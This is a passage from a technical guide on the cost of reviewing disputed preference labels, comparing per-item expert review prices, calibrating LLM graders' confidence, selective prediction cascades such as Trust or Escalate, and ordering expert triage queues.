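At the cheap end, review costs less than $0.50 an item. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots in Chinese civil cases, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. Each checked 800 consultations for completeness in 15 hours, which works out to a little over a minute and $0.28 per consultation. Validators for *MRMR* (2025), a test of retrieval across text and images, took four minutes on average to check a labelled question, which comes to $0.47 at the base rate of $7 an hour.

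Clinicians cost far more. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted sets of scoring criteria. Each set took an average of 17.7 minutes and, at $100 an hour, cost about $29.50. Writing criteria is probably more work than choosing between two answers, so this may overstate the cost of a medical adjudication.

Other projects suggest that experts outside medicine are expensive too. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) reports that a researcher received $100 an hour to write test questions for OpenAI. *ProfBench* (2025), which covers tasks for people with doctorates, MBAs or similar experience, often paid annotators more per hour than full-time jobs in the same fields, and each task took an annotator 10 to 20 hours. Auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours building *FinancialAuditBench* (2026),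 and a senior auditor settled disagreements.

The table puts the three per-item figures into the example, keeping a wrong label at $60 and the experts at 95% accuracy.

| Price of a review | Cost per item | t | Bands that go to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal check in *LexPilot* | $0.28 | 0.055 | All three |
| Validation in *MRMR* | $0.47 | 0.058 | All three |
| The example | $10 | 0.217 | Middle only |
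| Clinician's criteria in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | $29.50 | 0.542 | None |

When a review costs less than $6, every band goes to an expert, and when it costs more than $24, none does. Two projects with equally good graders and the same 2,000 objections can therefore need opposite policies. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the escalation threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and adds that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust the threshold when costs change.

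The low figures may understate the cost of reviewing a disputed item. They come from routine checking, and a disputed item is likely to take longer than an average one. Multiplying time by an hourly rate also leaves out recruitment, training and platform fees.

Review costs also differ within a project. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each item has its own rejection cost. At $60 an hour, a two-minute check of a date costs $2, which gives t = 0.083. Spending 40 minutes reading a whole lease costs $40, which gives t = 0.717, so the team should escalate a dispute that requires this only if a mistake about a lease costs more than $60.

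The rule leaves out the cost of running the grader because the team has already paid it by the time the objection arrives. That cost is also usually small. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that a language model costs between $0.0025 and $0.36 per example, depending on the model, compared with £0.41 for three labels from crowdworkers.

### What a wrong label costs

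A wrong label has no market price, and c is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. For training data, one approach is to estimate how many extra correct labels would make up for one wrong label.

Suppose a team wants to measure how often people prefer one kind of answer to another, and annotators flip a small share e of the labels at random. The flips shrink the measured margin of preference by a factor of 1 − 2e. The team can correct for this if it knows e, but it then needs more labels for the same precision. When people are almost evenly split, the number of labels must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², or roughly 1 + 4e, so the team needs about four extra labels for each wrong one. When people split 90 to 10, it needs about eleven.

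The *Cheems* annotators completed about 40 comparisons a day, or one every 12 minutes in an eight-hour day. At the $7 an hour that *LexPilot* paid undergraduates, a comparison would cost $1.40. A random error would cost between $6 and $16, which is below the $22 at which a $10 review breaks even. On these figures, a team with a large training set shouldn't send random errors to experts.

This calculation fails when the errors are systematic. If annotators keep choosing the longer answer against the guidelines, more labels from them will contain the same mistake. To estimate the cost of such errors, the team can train one reward model on the original labels and another on labels that experts have corrected, then compare the two on a test set it trusts. If correcting 1,000 labels improves the model as much as adding 20,000 new labels at $1.40 apiece, each correction is worth $28. If a review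 costs $10, t is then 0.407, and the middle band is still worth escalating.

For test data, the cost of a wrong label depends on the decision that the test informs. In the blind adjudication by Li and colleagues, correcting the HaluEval labels, including 28 that GPT-6 had rightly disputed, reversed the ranking of JEV and GPT-6. Suppose buying the worse grader would cost a company $20,000, and correcting those 28 labels would prevent that purchase. Each correction is then worth about $714 on average, t falls to 0.064, and all three bands of the example should go to an expert. If one grader had led by 100 items, the same corrections would not have changed the ranking and would have been worth very little to the company.

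A team usually doesn't know in advance who will use a test or how close the results will be, so it has to guess. The guess matters less as c grows. Raising c from $700 to $7,000 only lowers t from 0.064 to 0.051, because the expert's 5% error rate makes up nearly all of t at the higher value.

### Charging more for a silent replacement

So far, overriding a correct label has cost $60, the same as leaving a wrong one in place. Suppose the team instead sets the cost of silently replacing a correct label at $180. An override then costs (1 − p) × $180 on average, which is less than the $13 for escalation only when p is above 1 − 13/180 = 0.928.

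The high band, at 0.85, no longer qualifies for overriding. Overriding it would cost $27 an item, so its 300 objections go to an expert and the total rises from $20,800 to $22,000. If the team kept overriding the high band, the total would be $26,200, slightly more than the cost of sending all 2,000 objections to experts. An expert's mistake still costs $60 in these figures, because an expert's ruling leaves a record. Raising that to $180 when an expert replaces a correct label would lower the override threshold only from 0.928 to 0.925.

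A wrong override may not deserve a heavier penalty than a wrong label left in place. A reward model that trains on a wrong pair is pushed in the same wrong direction whether a person or a grader chose the label. A wrong label left in place can also go unnoticed if the team doesn't store the grader's objection. Overrides can go unnoticed too, but a few extra columns in the dataset that keep the original labels and mark the ones software changed would mostly solve that problem.

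The better argument for penalizing wrong overrides more heavily is that a grader's mistakes tend to resemble one another. Overriding the high band replaces 45 correct labels. If those errors are unrelated, the other pairs will mostly outweigh them. But if the annotator had rightly chosen a short answer over a padded one in all 45 cases, the reward model may learn that padding is good. Annotators can also share a mistake, for example when they all misread the same guideline, so the heavier penalty makes sense where the grader's errors are more uniform than the annotators'. Experts can check whether they are by reading a sample of the replaced labels.

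The factor of three is an assumption, but the decision about the high band doesn't depend on it. Review is cheaper when a silent replacement costs more than $87. Reviewing the band wastes $1,200 if the true cost is $60, while overriding it loses $4,200 if the true cost is $180. If those are the only two possibilities, the team should review when it thinks the chance of the $180 cost is above 22%, which seems a low bar for most preference data.

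A team can also work out the costs implied by a rule it already has. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas that link a pair of rejection thresholds to these costs. If the team in the example overrode only above 0.95, it would be acting as if removing a correct label cost $260, more than four times as much as leaving a wrong one. Seeing the implied cost may persuade the team to change the threshold.

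### Labels on a scale

Many preference forms ask how much better one answer is than the other, for example on a five-point scale: A much better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, B much better. A label on this scale can be wrong by one to four steps, so a single cost for all errors doesn't fit.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) covers this case, because its version of Chow's rule allows any table of costs for confusing one label with another. The rule is to find the label with the lowest expected cost, then request a review if that cost is higher than the cost of reviewing.

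Suppose each step of error costs $15, so the largest possible error still costs $60. The annotator recorded "A slightly better" and the grader returned "B slightly better". The team thinks each has a 40% chance of being right, with a 20% chance of a tie. Ignoring the grader and overriding the annotator each cost $15 on average. Recording a tie costs only $12, although neither the annotator nor the grader proposed it. An expert who charges $10 and is one step off in 5% of cases costs $10.75 on average, so escalating is the cheapest option, by $1.25. If the expert charged $12, recording a tie without review would be cheaper.

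Disputes between neighbouring positions are not worth reviewing at these prices. If the annotator recorded a tie, the grader returned "A slightly better", and one of them is right, choosing the more likely of the two costs at most $7.50 on average. This supports Nahum and colleagues' decision to count an objection to a summary's score only when the two scores differed by more than one point.

### Leaving the label unresolved

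The team can also leave an item unresolved, for which Yang and colleagues charge a fixed penalty, u. In the example, escalating costs $13 whatever p is, and u doesn't depend on p either, so with enough experts available, the team only needs the cheaper of these two options. If u is $15, the team never leaves an item unresolved, and if u is $12, it never escalates. If u is $8, the team should leave all 2,000 items unresolved, since even ignoring the low band costs $9 an item.

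In their simulations, Yang and colleagues set the penalty for leaving an item unresolved at half the cost of a wrong label in one case and a quarter in the other. In the example, that would be $30 or $15, and escalating would still be cheaper. Their model also allows experts to be less reliable on some items, because the final judge can share the earlier judges' bias, and this can change the result. If an expert is right only 85% of the time on a certain kind of dispute, escalating costs $19 per item, so leaving those items unresolved at $15 is cheaper.

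In their simulations, the assumed costs also strongly affected data quality. One inspection by another judge cost 1 unit. When a wrong label cost 20 units and the first label had a 70% chance of being right, the lowest-cost policy was to accept that label immediately, so 30% of cases ended with an accepted wrong label. When a wrong label cost 80 units and an unresolved one 20, that share fell to 8% in the version with two kinds of bias.

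For training data, u can be very low. A team that drops a disputed comparison can buy a new one for $1.40. If the new label is 95% accurate, the replacement costs $4.40 on average, counting the chance of another $60 error. These figures favor deleting and replacing all 2,000 disputed items, at an expected cost of $8,800, but they leave out the value of the deleted items. Graders and annotators probably disagree more often on hard comparisons, so a team that always deletes disputed items will gradually fill its training set with easy ones. The team should add something to u to account for this, though the right amount is hard to estimate.

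### A fixed number of expert hours

Many teams have a fixed number of expert hours for review. Chow considered this version of the problem in 1957, when he looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. *MOBA* (2019) explains that a model with a cap on rejections needs the costs of errors but not the cost of a rejection. If both kinds of error cost the same and every review takes equally long, the team needs no cost figures and can send experts the items with p closest to one half until the hours run out.

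Franc and colleagues proved that the fixed budget and the fixed price lead to the same kind of rule, which sets a threshold on the expected cost of deciding without review. The budget changes only the threshold's value. If many items fall exactly on the threshold, the rule picks among them at random.

This happens in the example if the team has 60 expert hours. At ten minutes a review, that is enough for 360 of the 700 objections in the middle band. All 700 have the same p, so the team picks 360 at random to review and ignores the other 340, for a total cost of $25,560. If it can leave those 340 unresolved at $15 each, the total falls to $21,480.

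The budget also determines how much another hour of expert time is worth. Without the unresolved option, each further review in the middle band would remove 0.40 wrong labels on average, because it replaces a 45% chance of error with a 5% chance. That is worth $24. An hour of six reviews is therefore worth $144 and costs $60, so the team should ask for more hours. The middle band is finished after about 117 hours, and a review in either of the other bands removes only 0.10 wrong labels, which makes an hour worth $36. A team that pays by the hour should stop there, but one with salaried experts who have nothing else to do should let them continue.

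Disputes that take longer or matter more need a different ranking. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance that an answer is wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much it matters and what the review costs. An expert could settle four ordinary disputes from the middle band in the 40 minutes it takes to read a lease, and save $96. If the label on the lease also has a 45% chance of being wrong, reviewing it is worthwhile only if an error there costs more than $240.

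## Can a grader's confidence be trusted to apply the thresholds?

The cost rule needs a value of p, the probability that the human label is wrong, for each group of objections. In the example, the team had already sorted its 2,000 objections into groups with p values of 15%, 45% and 85%. A real team has to sort its own objections, and the grader's confidence is the obvious thing to sort by.

Using the grader's confidence as p would be a mistake. With two possible answers, a grader's confidence in the one it picks is never below 0.5, so a team that did this would never ignore an objection. It would also override every label the grader disputed with confidence above 0.783, including the lease label, where the grader picked B at 0.84. Confidence can still help sort objections, but the team has to use its own adjudicated disputes to learn how often the grader is right at each level of confidence.

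### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. If the instructions allow only the answers "A" and "B", software can read the probability of each. The reward model's σ(score difference) and JEV's label probabilities can be used in the same way.

The second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The third is to run the grader many times and count how often it gives the same answer, which is how the lease objection got its 42 out of 50. Repetition takes more compute and measures only consistency, so a grader that misreads the clause the same way every time will score 50 out of 50.

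The choice between token probabilities and stated confidence depends partly on the provider. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities and that Google's Gemini stopped returning them at version 3.1 Pro. Of the three big commercial families, only OpenAI's GPT models still do. The older advice was to prefer token probabilities, because stated numbers ran too high and clustered on round values. Hsiao found that better instructions now largely fix this. Hsiao warned the model that it had been overconfident and told it to argue for both answers before deciding. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether texts were faithful to their sources, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points.

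*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) reports much worse results for GPT-5.6-terra, a recent OpenAI model. The model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, predicted how 100 rolls of each would come out, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its predictions were about equally far off whether the description contained no information or a weak hint, but its confidence averaged 90.9 with no information and 0.4 with a weak hint. Predicting dice isn't much like comparing answers, and Lail tested only one model with one prompt design, so this doesn't refute Hsiao. Still, a team should test stated confidence with its own prompt and items before relying on it.

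### Calibration and ranking

A grader is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its verdicts at 0.9 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a grader returns 100 verdicts at 0.95, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.65, of which 60 are right, the gaps are 15 and 5 points and the calibration error is 10 points.

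Sorting objections has a different requirement, that correct verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence ranks them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

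A grader can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it is right 80% of the time and always returns 0.8, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, so no threshold can pick out its mistakes. If it returns 0.99 on every item it gets right and 0.97 on every item it gets wrong, its calibration is poor but a threshold at 0.98 catches every error. A team with some adjudicated cases can correct poor calibration by rescaling the confidence scores, but this can't fix a poor ranking because it leaves the order of the items unchanged.

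### Letting the grader decide only some items

*Selective prediction* uses the ranking. The grader decides an item if its confidence is at least some threshold λ, and otherwise abstains. Its *coverage* is the share of items it decides. Raising λ lowers coverage and, if the ranking is good, also lowers the error rate among the items the grader decides. A *risk-coverage curve* plots that error rate against coverage.

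The figures that Li and colleagues published for JEV give three points on such a curve, for 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval.

| JEV decides if its confidence is | Coverage | Error rate among the items it decides |
|---|---|---|
| anything | 100% | about 11.5% |
| at least 0.9 | 77% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 48% | 2.2% |

If JEV's confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, every row of the last column would show 11.5%. JEV was right on only 55.1% of the 214 items where its confidence was below 0.6. These error rates are calculated as if every supplied label were correct, but adjudication found many wrong labels in HaluEval.

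### *Trust or Escalate*

A curve measured on one sample may look better than it is. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) showed how to choose λ with a statistical guarantee about agreement with people.

They first checked whether the judge's confidence matched its accuracy. On one set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72% of items, and its token probabilities missed its actual accuracy by an average of 22 points, mostly by being too high. Its stated confidence was no better. Their alternative, *simulated annotators*, prompts the judge five times, each time with five examples of one real annotator's preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities. Confidence in the verdict falls when the simulated annotators disagree. This method cut the calibration error to 9.5 points and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. Most of the gain may come from varying the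 prompt rather than from imitating people, because when the researchers assigned the labels in the examples at random, the calibration error was still only 11.3 points and AUROC was 0.71.

The next step chooses the threshold using a *calibration set*, which in their main experiments was 500 comparisons that people had labelled. The team sets α, the rate of disagreement with people that it will tolerate, and δ, the risk that the guarantee fails. Software starts at a very high threshold, such as 0.999. It counts the calibration items on which the judge's confidence meets the threshold, and how many of those the judge labels differently from people. From these counts it computes an upper bound, which is the highest true disagreement rate that would still produce so few disagreements with probability δ. If the bound is no higher than α, the software tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops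 the first time the bound exceeds α and keeps the previous threshold.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and 200 calibration items meet the current threshold. With 12 disagreements, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 15, the observed rate is 7.5%, but the bound is about 10.5%, so the threshold fails. The search must stop at the first failure because testing every possible threshold would eventually find one that passes by luck.

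The resulting guarantee is

P(judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration set.

The last step is a cascade of three models, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral-7B, a small model, judges each item first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the item goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model also falls short, to GPT-4-turbo. If no model meets its threshold, the item gets no verdict.

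On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade decided 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as δ = 10% requires. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it decided every comparison. Taking its confidence at face value, by accepting every verdict with confidence of 0.9 or above, met the target in 42% of splits. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, the target was 85%. The cascade decided 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of splits, while taking confidence at face value met it in 0.1%.

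People also disagreed more on the items where the cascade abstained. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on those items, compared with 90.2% on the items it decided. In a preference dataset, some of a grader's low confidence therefore reflects real disagreement among people.

All three models are now old, but the procedure works with any grader that returns a confidence score. It assumes that future items resemble the calibration set. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) notes that methods of this kind typically assume independent samples from a single distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild breach of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time.

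### The JEV cascade

Li and colleagues ran a similar cascade with current models in September 2026. JEV judges each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and software averages the probabilities. If the average for one answer is at least 0.9, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict. "Escalation" here means sending the pair to a more expensive model, and no person takes part.

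The researchers fixed the rule for choosing the threshold before looking at any test results. They used 96 pairs to set the threshold, then tested it unchanged on 1,610 other pairs.

| Pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | Cascade's accuracy | GPT-6 alone | Fee, as a share of GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
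| All (1,610) | 31% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |

The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.7 points. Adding a cheap grader to an expensive one can improve accuracy because the two make different mistakes, and JEV passed 85% of the pairs it got wrong to GPT-6. Most of the gain and the saving came from RewardBench, which supplies 83% of the pairs. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, the cascade saved a third of the fee and was slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

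Reward models can also serve as the first stage. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, sent the comparisons a reward model was uncertain about to a language model. This worked significantly better than sending randomly chosen comparisons at the same cost.

The way a team chooses the threshold matters as much as the grader. Li and colleagues give each labelled item a score d, which is +1 if the cascade is right and GPT-6 alone is wrong, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if they do equally well. A simple rule takes the most permissive threshold at which the average of d is at least −0.02, a loss of at most two points. A stricter rule also allows for sampling error:

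average of d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02,

where s is the standard deviation of d and n the number of labelled items.

In repeated simulated draws, the simple rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points in about 45% of cases, and more labels didn't help. The rule always picks the most permissive threshold that appears to pass, so the actual loss lands near the tolerance, sometimes above it and sometimes below. With about 100 local labels, the stricter rule cut the risk of losing more than two points to about 5%. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%.

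The researchers then ran the stricter rule live on 570 pairs from two new sets of hard questions, where JEV alone scored 76.1% and GPT-6 alone scored 90.2%. The rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 and sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. The cascade also scored 90.2%, at 75.5% of the fee for using GPT-6 alone. With a weak initial grader, the procedure stayed accurate but saved little money.

### Where confidence fails

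The thresholds depend on the grader being less confident when it is wrong, but a well-presented wrong answer can keep its confidence high. RM-Bench, a test of graders, contains pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. On these pairs, the AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the two answers had the same style. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV's error rate was 7.9% on the misleading pairs and 3.0% on the matched ones. When checking preference labels, a grader may well confidently dispute the label of an annotator who rightly prefers a short answer to a padded one.

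The graders' confidence was useless when they had to check long prose for false statements without a reference text. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on 53.5%, 54% and 56% of 200 responses, hardly better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96. JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, so no threshold could have separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. GPT-6, which Li and colleagues didn't run on these responses, may do better.

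The standard way to repair calibration is *temperature scaling*. It converts a confidence q into log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), divides by a constant T, and converts back. A T above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away. Li and colleagues fitted T for JEV on a sample from each benchmark and got 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval. A confidence of 0.95 would become 0.99, 0.80 or 0.66 respectively. On new items from the same benchmarks, scaling improved JEV's probabilities on HaluEval but made them worse on the other two. The samples had only 64, 32 and 32 items, which is probably too few to fit T reliably.

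*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate confidence from a model's internal activations. A team can use them only on models whose activations it can access, which rules out most commercial graders.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) calibrates the grader to the distribution of people's preferences instead of to one correct answer. If 70% of people prefer B, the right confidence in B is 0.7. When the grader disputes a label of A with that confidence, we can't tell from the 0.7 whether the annotator made a mistake.

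Grading each pair again with the answers swapped is an easy way to expose some false confidence. If a grader returns 0.95 for B, then 0.95 for A after the swap, its average confidence in each answer is 0.5. JEV changed its verdict after a swap on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and its first verdict had a confidence of at least 0.9 on only three of those 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 52% of its reversals, and averaging its confidence over the two orders raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91.

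### Why a guarantee over all items fails on disputed labels

Even a perfectly calibrated grader whose threshold comes with a guarantee can be wrong most of the time when it confidently disputes a label. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* applies to all the items the grader decides, taken together. The annotator agreed with the grader on most of those items, so the grader's verdict changes nothing there. A team considering an override cares only about the items where the two disagreed.

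Suppose the calibration set used expert rulings, so that at most a share α of the grader's confident verdicts are wrong. Let D be the share of its confident verdicts that conflict with the human label. At worst, every wrong verdict falls among those conflicts, so

P(grader is wrong | it is confident and the label disagrees) ≤ α/D.

If α is 5% and the grader disputes 8% of the labels on which it is confident, the guarantee allows up to 5 out of every 8 of those objections to be wrong. If it disputes 5% or less, all of its confident objections could be wrong.

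If the calibration labels come from ordinary annotators, the guarantee is even less useful. It covers only agreement with the kind of label the team is trying to check, and on a disputed item the grader has already disagreed with that label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which estimates a grader's error rates and puts confidence intervals on the results, also treats the human judgment as the truth.

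*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, measured how much less accurate a grader can be on disputed items, although its disputes were between two models rather than a model and a person. A DeepSeek model agreed with a person on 91.4% of verdicts overall, but on only three in five of the 252 items where Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed with DeepSeek.

The earlier odds formula gives a first estimate for disputes between a grader and a human annotator if we replace the grader's overall accuracy g with its confidence q. This assumes that q is calibrated over all items and that the annotator's accuracy h does not depend on q.

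| Grader's confidence | Label wrong, annotator 85% accurate | 95% accurate | 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 48% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 61% | 32% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 50% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 84% | 67% |

With an annotator who is 95% accurate and the costs from the earlier example, overriding is the lowest-cost choice only when the grader's confidence is above about 0.986. The grader's confidence in the lease objection is 0.84, which is almost exactly at the threshold between ignoring and escalating.

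The table is still a guess. People are probably more accurate than usual on the easy items where the grader is confident, which would make its confident objections less likely to be right than the table suggests. In the audit by Nahum and colleagues, objections made with over 95% confidence were right over two-thirds of the time. That is well short of 95% and may not reach the 78.3% at which overriding is worthwhile in the example.

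Temperature scaling can't make this correction. Dividing the log-odds by a constant never moves a confidence across 0.5, whereas an objection at 0.9 may have only a 32% chance of being right. The team needs to add a constant as well:

log-odds that the label is wrong = a + b × log(q/(1 − q)).

If the assumptions behind the table held, b would be 1 and a would be log((1 − h)/h), which is about −2.9 for an annotator who is 95% accurate. In practice, the team should fit a and b to objections that experts have adjudicated.

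### How many adjudicated objections a threshold needs

Suppose the team wants to override the human label whenever the grader objects above some level of confidence, and has experts rule blind on a random sample of those objections. A ruling of "no clear winner" counts against overriding, since B would be wrong too. The exact binomial interval gives the range of true precision consistent with the number of rulings that support overriding. It uses the same calculation as the bound in *Trust or Escalate*.

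| Adjudicated objections | Grader right | 95% interval for objection precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 62% to 97% |
| 100 | 85 | 76% to 91% |
| 300 | 255 | 80% to 89% |

The observed precision is 85% in every row, but only the last row's interval is entirely above the 78.3% override threshold. Twenty cases are too few for this decision. A hundred are enough to rule out a bad override rule, but often not enough to show that a rule should be approved.

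If the team wants 95% confidence that the grader's precision is above 78.3%, the grader has to be right in at least 86 of 100 cases. A grader whose true precision is 85% would fail that test more than half the time. With 300 cases, it would need to be right in at least 248, and it would pass almost nine times in ten. Fewer cases are needed when the grader's precision is further above the threshold, so a grader that is right in 95% of its confident objections would nearly always pass with 100 cases.

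Failing the test isn't very expensive, because the objections keep going to experts. In the high band of the example, an expert ruling costs $13 on average and an override $9, so 300 rulings cost $1,200 more than 300 overrides. But the band contained only 300 objections, and measuring its precision this well would take all of them, so overriding could start saving money only with the next batch. On a single small project, an override rule based on confidence may never save enough to cover the cost of validating it.

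The fitted curve needs fewer cases at each confidence level because it uses all the cases together, but it assumes that precision changes smoothly with confidence. Either way, the result applies only to one grader, one prompt, one group of annotators and one kind of item. If any of these changes, the team needs new rulings.

### What the annotator's own confidence adds

The formula for disputes also contains h, the annotator's accuracy, which can differ from item to item. Annotators often know when they are guessing, and a form can include a field for them to say so.

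In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (June 2026), Thennal D K and Hatzel collected confidence ratings from human annotators and GPT-5 on judgments of story similarity. For each of 100 sets of stories, one annotator in India, one in Nigeria and GPT-5 read a reference story and two others, chose the one whose narrative was closer to the reference, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

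| GPT-5's confidence | Annotator's confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 97.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 94.6% |
| 5 | Low | 66.7% |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | About chance |
| 4 | 2 or 3 | Moderate |
| 2 or 3 | Any | About chance |

The paper gives the 66.7% for an annotator confidence of 1 but also says that nobody chose 1, so the exact confidence level is unclear. With only 100 sets of stories, some rows are based on very few judgments, and the odd result for a GPT-5 confidence of 4 may be noise.

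GPT-5 gave a confidence of 5 on 69 of the 100 sets and agreed with the annotators on those sets 92.8% of the time. On the other 31, it agreed about 55% of the time, calculated from the published totals. Those 31 sets produced 28 of the 38 disagreements, so a team that ignored every objection below full confidence would have dismissed about three-quarters of them.

That leaves ten disagreements in which GPT-5 was fully confident. No expert adjudicated them, so the study can't show who was right. Agreement is high when both sides are sure, which means such conflicts are rare, but the agreement rate doesn't show which side is right when they occur.

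In principle, the annotator's confidence could change the decision. Suppose expert rulings show that annotators are right 98% of the time when they say they are sure and 75% of the time when they say they are not. By the formula, an objection the grader makes with 0.95 confidence has a 28% chance of being right against a sure annotator and an 86% chance against an unsure one. At the prices in the example, the team would send the first case to an expert and override the annotator's label in the second.

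Low confidence can also mean that the annotator saw little difference between the answers. In the story study, a score of 2 meant that the choice "could go either way". Lail draws a similar distinction for graders. More labels reduce uncertainty caused by ignorance, but not uncertainty caused by real disagreement among people. If the annotator meant that the answers were about equal, overriding the label wouldn't improve it, so the form should offer a tie separately from the confidence rating.

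Annotators should give the rating with the label, before they learn of any objection, since a rating given afterwards partly measures how persuasive the grader was. Some people will also click 5 on everything, so the team should compare ratings with expert rulings and ignore the ratings of anyone whose labels rated 5 are wrong as often as those rated 3.

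## Which objections should reviewers see first?

The curve fitted to adjudicated disputes gives each new objection a probability p that the human label is wrong. Many teams have more objections than their experts have time to read, so they need a *triage queue*, an ordered list of disputed items. Its order determines which errors the experts fix before time runs out.

### Probability, cost and time

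The simplest queue starts with the labels most likely to be wrong. In *Clean or Annotate* (2021), annotators label 10,000 examples once, software ranks the labels in this order, and annotators label the top 1,000 twice more so that a majority can decide. One ranking it tests puts the examples with the largest training loss first. A reward model can rank preference labels in the same way, because its loss is largest on pairs where it scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one.

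Ranking by p works well if every review takes equally long and every error does the same damage. Suppose instead that an expert has one hour for five disputes that differ in both respects, and that any item the expert doesn't reach keeps its human label. An expert who is right 95% of the time lowers the chance of an error from p to 0.05, so a review reduces the expected damage by (p − 0.05) × the damage an error would do.

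| Dispute | p | Cost of an error | Minutes | Average saving | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of a chat reply | 0.85 | $60 | 10 | $48 | $4.80 |
| Steps of a proof | 0.70 | $60 | 30 | $39 | $1.30 |
| Date in a biography | 0.45 | $60 | 2 | $24 | $12.00 |
| Drug dose, in a test set | 0.30 | $700 | 25 | $175 | $7.00 |
| Lease summary | 0.22 | $60 | 40 | $10.20 | $0.26 |

An expert who works down the table in order of p settles the first three disputes in 42 minutes, has no time for the drug dose, and saves $111. If the expert works in order of saving per minute instead, they settle the date, the drug dose and the chat reply in 37 minutes and save $247. The expert's time costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, so the lease isn't worth reviewing even if there is time left.

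The best order also depends on what happens to the items nobody reviews. Suppose software overrides the human label whenever p is above one half. The override on the chat reply would be right 85% of the time, so reviewing it would save only $6, or $0.60 a minute. The saving from reviewing the proof would drop to $0.50 a minute. A team that never overrides should therefore start with the labels most likely to be wrong, other things being equal. If the team does override, it should spend its expert time on items where p is close to one half.

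The review time for an item should include the minutes spent by everyone who has to look at it. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) tries to correct as many labels as possible within a fixed budget, and accounts for hard items needing more opinions to reach a majority. It puts clearly mislabelled items first, difficult ones later and apparently correct ones last, then re-ranks the remaining items after each batch. If the chat reply needed three experts instead of one, its saving per minute would fall from $4.80 to about $1.60.

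An item can also return to the queue after a review. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) lets its ranking select the same item repeatedly, and argues that repeated checks by one annotator can reduce errors about as well as checks by several. This seems optimistic, because an annotator who misread the guidelines the first time will probably misread them again. If three judges each err 10% of the time, taking their majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%, but this assumes their errors are unrelated.

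### Rulings that help with other items

Some rulings can settle more than one dispute. Suppose 30 disputes about lease summaries are all about whether a summary may leave out a fee, and the guidelines don't cover this. If one ruling settled all 30, its value would rise from $10.20 to $306. At $7.65 a minute, the lease would move from last place in the queue to second.

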